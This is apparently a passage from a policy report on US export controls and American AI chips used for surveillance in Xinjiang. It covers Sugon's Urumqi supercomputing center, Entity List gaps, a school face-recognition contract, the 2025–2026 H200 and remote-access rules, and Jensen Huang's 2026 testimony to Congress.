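The supercomputer limit is part of an end-use control, a rule that depends on how the buyer will use a product. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a license for any controlled item they know is for a supercomputer in China, even an ordinary chip or a repair part. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in the high-precision arithmetic that TOP500 uses, or 200 petaflops at a lower precision. The system must also fit within 41,600 cubic feet, roughly a hall 20 meters square and 3 meters high.

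The 2019 machine runs at 3.9 petaflops, about 4 percent of the required 100, and adding the 2018 machine brings the total to 6.3. Reaching 100 petaflops would take about 26 copies of the 2019 machine, or some 3,300 servers. Sugon had planned room for 50,000 servers, so the complex could have held 3,300, but there is no public evidence that it did.

These limits hinder the training of large AI models more than they hinder video surveillance. In training, thousands of chips work on one problem and constantly exchange results, so slow chips and links are a serious handicap. Camera feeds can be processed separately, so a buyer who cannot get A100s can spread the same feeds over more V100s, though this takes more space and electricity. In low-precision arithmetic, the estimated 520 V100s in Urumqi match about 190 A100s.

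Even if the 2022 and 2023 limits had been in force when Sugon bought its chips, they would not have blocked the sale of any chip for either ranked machine. In 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips above the limits (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

### Sugon's listing and the center

An exporter would need a license for the same sale today because of the buyer, since Sugon's 2019 listing applies whatever a chip's performance.

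The October 2022 rule closed a gap in Sugon's listing. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the V100. A chip that went straight from a foreign factory to a Chinese buyer could fall outside the US regulations. BIS extended the license requirement for 28 organizations already on the Entity List, including Sugon, to many foreign-made products that depend on American technology or software. It explained that ordinary controls would not work well because many supercomputer parts come from outside the United States.

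This dealt with one of the two workarounds that Mozur and Clark had described. It did less about resellers, because a reseller who hides that Sugon is the customer breaks the rule, but someone still has to discover the violation. BIS also repeated its 2019 reasons for listing Sugon without adding Xinjiang to them.

BIS appears never to have listed the center itself. The 28 organizations include seven national supercomputing centers, such as those in Tianjin and Shenzhen, but not the Urumqi center. Nor is it among the five Xinjiang companies that BIS listed in March 2023. Sugon's own listing was enough to require a license as long as Sugon bought the chips, so the lack of a separate listing doesn't mean officials thought the center was harmless.

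The listings would leave a gap if an unlisted company bought chips for the center and the center was legally separate from Sugon. In 2025, BIS extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended that rule for a year from November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Chinese media named Sugon as the center's investor in 2015, so the rule might have covered the center. The 2024 proposal could have covered such a sale without any listing if the exporter knew about the center's police work.

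### The center's last TOP500 rankings

By June 2021, one of the center's two machines had dropped out of the TOP500 ranking. The other, almost certainly the faster V100 machine, ranked lower on each later list through November 2023, when the center appeared for the last time, at no. 467.

The machine's listed speed never changed, so it fell in the ranking because faster machines joined the list. It dropped between 26 and 61 places on each new list, including 43 on the last one it appeared on. Another drop of 34 places would have taken it out of the top 500, even if it was still running.

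The machine's presence on the TOP500 list until 2023 doesn't prove that it was still running, because a machine can stay on the list without a new test. In 2020, Mozur and Clark wondered whether Sugon could get chips powerful enough to keep the complex in the ranking. No third machine from the center ever appeared, possibly because of the export restrictions. But Chinese operators have also largely stopped reporting new machines to TOP500, so the center could have replaced its American GPUs with Chinese ones without the change appearing in the ranking.

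## American chips in Xinjiang and the export debate, 2025–2026

Since the Urumqi center left the TOP500, new information about American chips in Xinjiang has concerned other buildings and buyers. It is still relevant to the center because it shows more of what Intel and Nvidia knew about their Chinese customers, and how little computing power some surveillance needs.

### Partnerships with surveillance companies

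Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, reported for the Associated Press that Intel and Nvidia had worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems used across the country, including in Xinjiang and Tibet. The partnerships lasted until the United States imposed sanctions. The three companies probably include Hikvision and Dahua, the camera makers that BIS put on the Entity List in October 2019.

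The AP had much more inside material than Mozur and Clark did in 2020. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 people and went through thousands of procurement records. They also had a huge leak of emails and databases from inside a Chinese surveillance firm, and confidential papers from companies and government bodies that ran to tens of thousands of pages. But the investigation covered more than a dozen American companies, and its finding about Intel and Nvidia may rest partly on public marketing material, which the AP also used.

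Kang listed both chipmakers among the companies that knowingly sold to Chinese "police or surveillance companies". The partnerships are evidence of sales to surveillance companies, not directly to the police. But a chipmaker that helps a company put AI into its surveillance cameras almost certainly knows what the product is for. Intel and Nvidia said in 2020 that they were unaware of misuse. After the AP's findings, that is believable only if they meant particular abuses or particular buyers, such as the police in Urumqi.

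Nvidia told the AP that it does not make surveillance systems or software and does not work with police in China. Both statements could be true of a company whose chips are sold to police through camera makers. But in a post from 2013 or later, Nvidia had written that a Chinese police institute used its chips to research surveillance technology. In 2022 it posted on the Chinese social network WeChat that two surveillance firms, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and systems that identify people by their walk. Nvidia said those relationships had ended. The 2022 post is harder to explain than the old brochure about Urumqi because it came two years after the Times article. Intel told the AP that it follows export control policies.

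According to Kang, the flow of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after the sanctions and the outrage over Xinjiang. Chinese companies built on what they had already bought and replaced some of it. But procurement records showed that Intel and Nvidia chips were still critical to Chinese policing systems in 2025.

Xinjiang's police used other American technology before they used American chips. Three engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government told the AP that, after the deadly riots of July 2009, officials concluded in secret meetings that the police had missed the warning signs. The region's police and data systems already ran on products from IBM, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft, which the AP confirmed from government contracts, but the databases were not connected. The officials then set out to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies in one central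 database, six years before Sugon laid the foundation stone in Urumqi.

IBM's case suggests that a manufacturer can prohibit sales to police but can't always prevent them by itself. The company said it has prohibited sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, two years before the mass detentions began. Yet leaked emails and marketing posts showed that Chinese agents sold IBM's i2 data-analysis software to police in Xinjiang and elsewhere through the 2010s. IBM said it had no record of any sale of i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau.

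Four lawyers told the AP that sales like these could have gone against at least the spirit of US export law. The companies denied this. The United States banned exports of military and police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, but the ban does not account for newer technology or for general-purpose products, such as GPUs, that police can use. Raj Bhala, a trade lawyer at the University of Kansas, spoke only of "possible violations" and said that more facts were needed.

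### A school contract in Yanqi

The intended use of the chips is better documented for one far smaller purchase. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the American research nonprofit C4ADS, describes a contract for a "smart campus" at a vocational school in Yanqi, one of the two counties whose police had bought surveillance systems with Intel chips in 2019. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organization that also runs cities, farms and companies in Xinjiang, operates the school. The United States, the European Union and others have sanctioned the corps for its part in the persecution of the Uyghurs.

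The school signed the contract in October 2024 for 796,900 yuan (about $113,000), with the work due by March 2025. The contract called for 15 Hikvision face-recognition terminals, five for the cafeteria and ten for building entrances. Each can store 50,000 faces and identify one in less than 0.2 seconds. When a student breaks a curfew or enters a forbidden area, the system sends an alert with a photo. Ten desktop computers, each with an Intel Core i5 processor and an Nvidia RTX 4060 Ti graphics card, were to handle the face recognition.

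The RTX 4060 Ti is a gaming card that went on sale in 2023 for about $400. It scores about 1,400 on the measure BIS uses for its chip limits, far below the 4,800 at which a license becomes necessary. The plug-in V100, probably the chip in the center's 2019 machine, scores about 1,800.

10 × 1,400 = 14,000

14,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 8

The school's ten cards could therefore do about as much low-precision arithmetic as eight of the center's estimated 520 V100s. This much smaller system was still enough for the school's purpose. For the price of an ordinary gaming card, a buyer can now get close to the performance of a chip that was among the best for AI in 2018.

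The contract shows what the school ordered but doesn't prove that the contractor installed it. Kondi goes beyond this evidence in places, writing that American technology "tracks" the students and counting face-recognition hardware as American although the terminals are from Hikvision, a Chinese company. Schools elsewhere in China use similar equipment at gates and in cafeterias. This system differs in the organization that runs it and in its setting, a region where critics describe vocational schools as places of indoctrination and forced assimilation. Kondi does not show that the police used the system or received its data.

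Kondi correctly treats the case as a gap in the performance thresholds. BIS had also put the corps on the Entity List in June 2021 over forced labor, so an American exporter who knew that a shipment was for the corps would have needed a license no matter how slow the chips were. But the school may be a separate legal entity, and its contractor could have bought gaming cards from any Chinese dealer without any exporter knowing about the school.

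Kondi found the contract by searching for mentions of data centers in about 420,000 projects that local authorities and the corps had approved in Xinjiang. Intel processors appeared across those projects, and some required compatibility with Nvidia and AMD products. All the American technology Kondi identified was below the export thresholds. A compatibility requirement is weaker evidence than an order because, as Kondi suggests, a buyer may only need new equipment to work with chips it already owns. Kondi also suggests that Chinese buyers may expect to get restricted chips later, legally or by smuggling, and warns against inferring broader patterns from the individual cases.

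The study's other case is China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary, which operates at least four data centers in the region, including one in Urumqi. It has contracts with the corps and serves a customer recorded only as "A Unit", a label Chinese officials generally use for military or intelligence bodies. The US Treasury bars Americans from trading the parent company's shares, but BIS has not put the company on the Entity List, so chip exporters do not need a license simply because it is the buyer.

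C4ADS (2026) recommends listing China Telecom and its subsidiaries, and requiring post-shipment checks on dual-use goods bound for regions with documented atrocities. Such checks might have caught a large order of V100s for Urumqi. They would be much harder for $400 cards bought from a shop, and American officials need Beijing's cooperation to inspect anything in China.

### Plans for 115,000 restricted chips

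In July 2025, Bloomberg reported on plans for much larger installations. According to Kondi's summary of the report, Chinese companies intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia AI chips in at least three dozen data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. Most of the chips were meant for Xinjiang, and all were under US export controls at the time.

That is more than 100 times the roughly 1,000 GPUs estimated for the two ranked machines in Urumqi, and the difference in computing power would be larger still. Nvidia's H100, the best-known restricted chip of those years, scores about 15,800. If all the planned chips were H100s, the comparison in low-precision arithmetic would be:

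115,000 × 15,800 ≈ 1.8 billion

520 × 1,800 + 480 × 300 ≈ 1.1 million

The planned data centers would then have about 1,700 times the capacity of the Urumqi machines.

But these were plans, and nobody has shown that the chips arrived. Local governments in China offer subsidies and land to companies that build data centers, which gives developers a reason to propose large projects using well-known chips before they can get them. Developers may also have counted on a change in the American rules.

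The plans do not show police use either. Xinjiang has cheap energy, cool weather and empty land, and a national program that began in 2022 encourages western regions to supply computing power to eastern cities. The distance causes delays for someone using an app in Shanghai but hardly matters for training AI models. Kondi notes that these could include models for predictive policing, but ties none of the planned chips to that use. Analyzing camera feeds does not require chips of this class, and commercial AI companies in the east seem the likelier customers.

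### A purchase by a listed supercomputing center

A 2026 purchase far from Xinjiang bears on how well the Entity List works against a known supercomputing center. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) describes a procurement notice of June 17, 2026, from the Shandong Computing Center, or National Supercomputing Center in Jinan, which BIS listed in 2021. A Tianjin company bid 148,500 yuan (about $22,000) and won the contract to supply Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card and its DGX Spark desktop computer for AI work.

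The notice gives the quantity only as "one batch". At U.S. launch prices of about $2,000 for the card and $4,000 for the computer, the money would buy at most ten devices. The buyer was a research team working on "edge" computing, which means running AI close to where the data is produced. Nothing in the notice links the purchase to the police.

The standard RTX 5090 needs a license for any customer in China, while Nvidia makes slower versions for the Chinese market. Radio Free Asia could not tell which version the Jinan center had chosen. Nvidia sells the DGX Spark openly in China. But because the center is on the Entity List, it should not be able to get either product without a license.

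The article is evidence that the center awarded a contract but, despite the headline, not that it received the goods. Even so, a listed institution openly named Nvidia products in a public notice five years after its listing, and a Chinese supplier bid on the contract. The police in Kizilsu had bought servers with Intel chips in a similar way in 2020. A domestic reseller that already has the goods in stock faces little risk from American export rules, and the manufacturer may never learn who the customer was.

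### The H200 decision and the November 2026 rule

While these reports were coming out, the Trump administration loosened the rules for direct sales to China and later tightened those for sales through other countries. In the summer of 2025, Nvidia reached a deal to sell China its H20 AI chip and give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. Kang reported that twenty former officials and security experts objected in a letter, saying the chips would end up with Chinese military and intelligence services whoever bought them.

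In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip at the time, in return for a 25 percent charge, according to Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025). The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory, so its score is more than three times the limit that BIS set in 2022. In his social media post, Trump cited American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers and promised conditions to protect national security, but did not mention surveillance. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic, also objected on national security grounds.

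The H200 still needs a license for export to China. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reported that by May 2026 the US government had approved some licenses for selected Chinese customers. Approval does not mean that the chips were delivered, and Huang has said that Nvidia's forecast includes nothing from China.

BIS can still consider surveillance in these decisions, because its October 2020 policy on human rights risks applies to nearly every sale that needs a license. An H200 sale should therefore get a review of those risks, which the sale of V100s to Sugon did not need before June 2019. BIS does not normally publish its decisions on individual applications, so outsiders can't easily tell how much weight it gives these risks. An ordinary buyer needs no license for the cards in the Yanqi contract, so BIS has no application to review.

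The newest rule targets purchases through other countries and remote use. A Chinese company that cannot import a restricted chip may be able to rent time on one in a data center abroad, for example in Malaysia, and use it over the internet. In a press release dated November 15, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule against this, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with public comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives November 16 as the filing date and November 19 as the effective date.

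According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer belongs to a qualifying American company. The firm reports that BIS cited the risk that someone in these five countries might divert the chips to a buyer the license did not cover. The rule also restores earlier license requirements for several groups of countries.

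BIS said in its press release that the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions and to keep sensitive technology from being used against US national security. It did not mention surveillance or human rights. The rule would not have affected the machines in Urumqi, because their chips were below the thresholds. Chinese police are also unlikely to send live camera feeds to a foreign data center. The rule could still matter indirectly, because a company might train a face-recognition model on rented chips abroad and then run it in Xinjiang on ordinary ones.

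### What Jensen Huang told Congress

In early December 2026, Huang answered questions from two House committees under oath and then testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Both chambers asked about Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of helping Chinese customers obtain restricted Nvidia chips.

In 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He did not repeat this in his House interview on December 1, where he said that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Republican majority wrote this summary, which is openly hostile to him. Two days later, he told the Senate committee more directly, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen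 Huang hearing*, 2026).

Huang told the House committees that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for checking customers. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang could not say what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had sold the company or why it had stopped. He also said he was not aware that the Chinese military used Nvidia chips. Megaspeed was already at the center of a national scandal, so Huang had more reason to know about its orders than about most. It is therefore easy to believe that in 2019 nobody at the top of Nvidia knew where about 520 V100s sold to Sugon were going. Such ignorance would still not be excusable, given Nvidia's earlier marketing about Urumqi.

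Huang (2026) listed new safeguards in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls, and its engineers have developed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help detect smuggling. Huang also wrote that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were passing them on to China or would do so. This narrow assurance does not cover unrestricted chips, which the V100s in Urumqi were when Sugon bought them, or customers about whom Nvidia had doubts but no firm belief.

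As Huang described them, none of the new measures is directed at surveillance or human rights, and his statement does not mention Xinjiang. The senators' opening statements also focused on other issues. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, spoke about smuggling, remote access and the AI race with China, and Warren spoke about the Chinese military (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

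The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarizes one exchange as Huang saying that he would still sell chips to a company involved in a genocide if the sale was legal. This is his critics' paraphrase of an answer to a hypothetical question, so it may be harsher than what he said. But Huang similarly wrote in his own statement that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". Intel's human rights policy goes further, at least on paper, because it promises to restrict or end business with abusive customers even when the sales are legal. Under Huang's principle, Nvidia could apparently have sold Sugon the V100s in 2018 even if it had known that they would analyze video for the Urumqi police.
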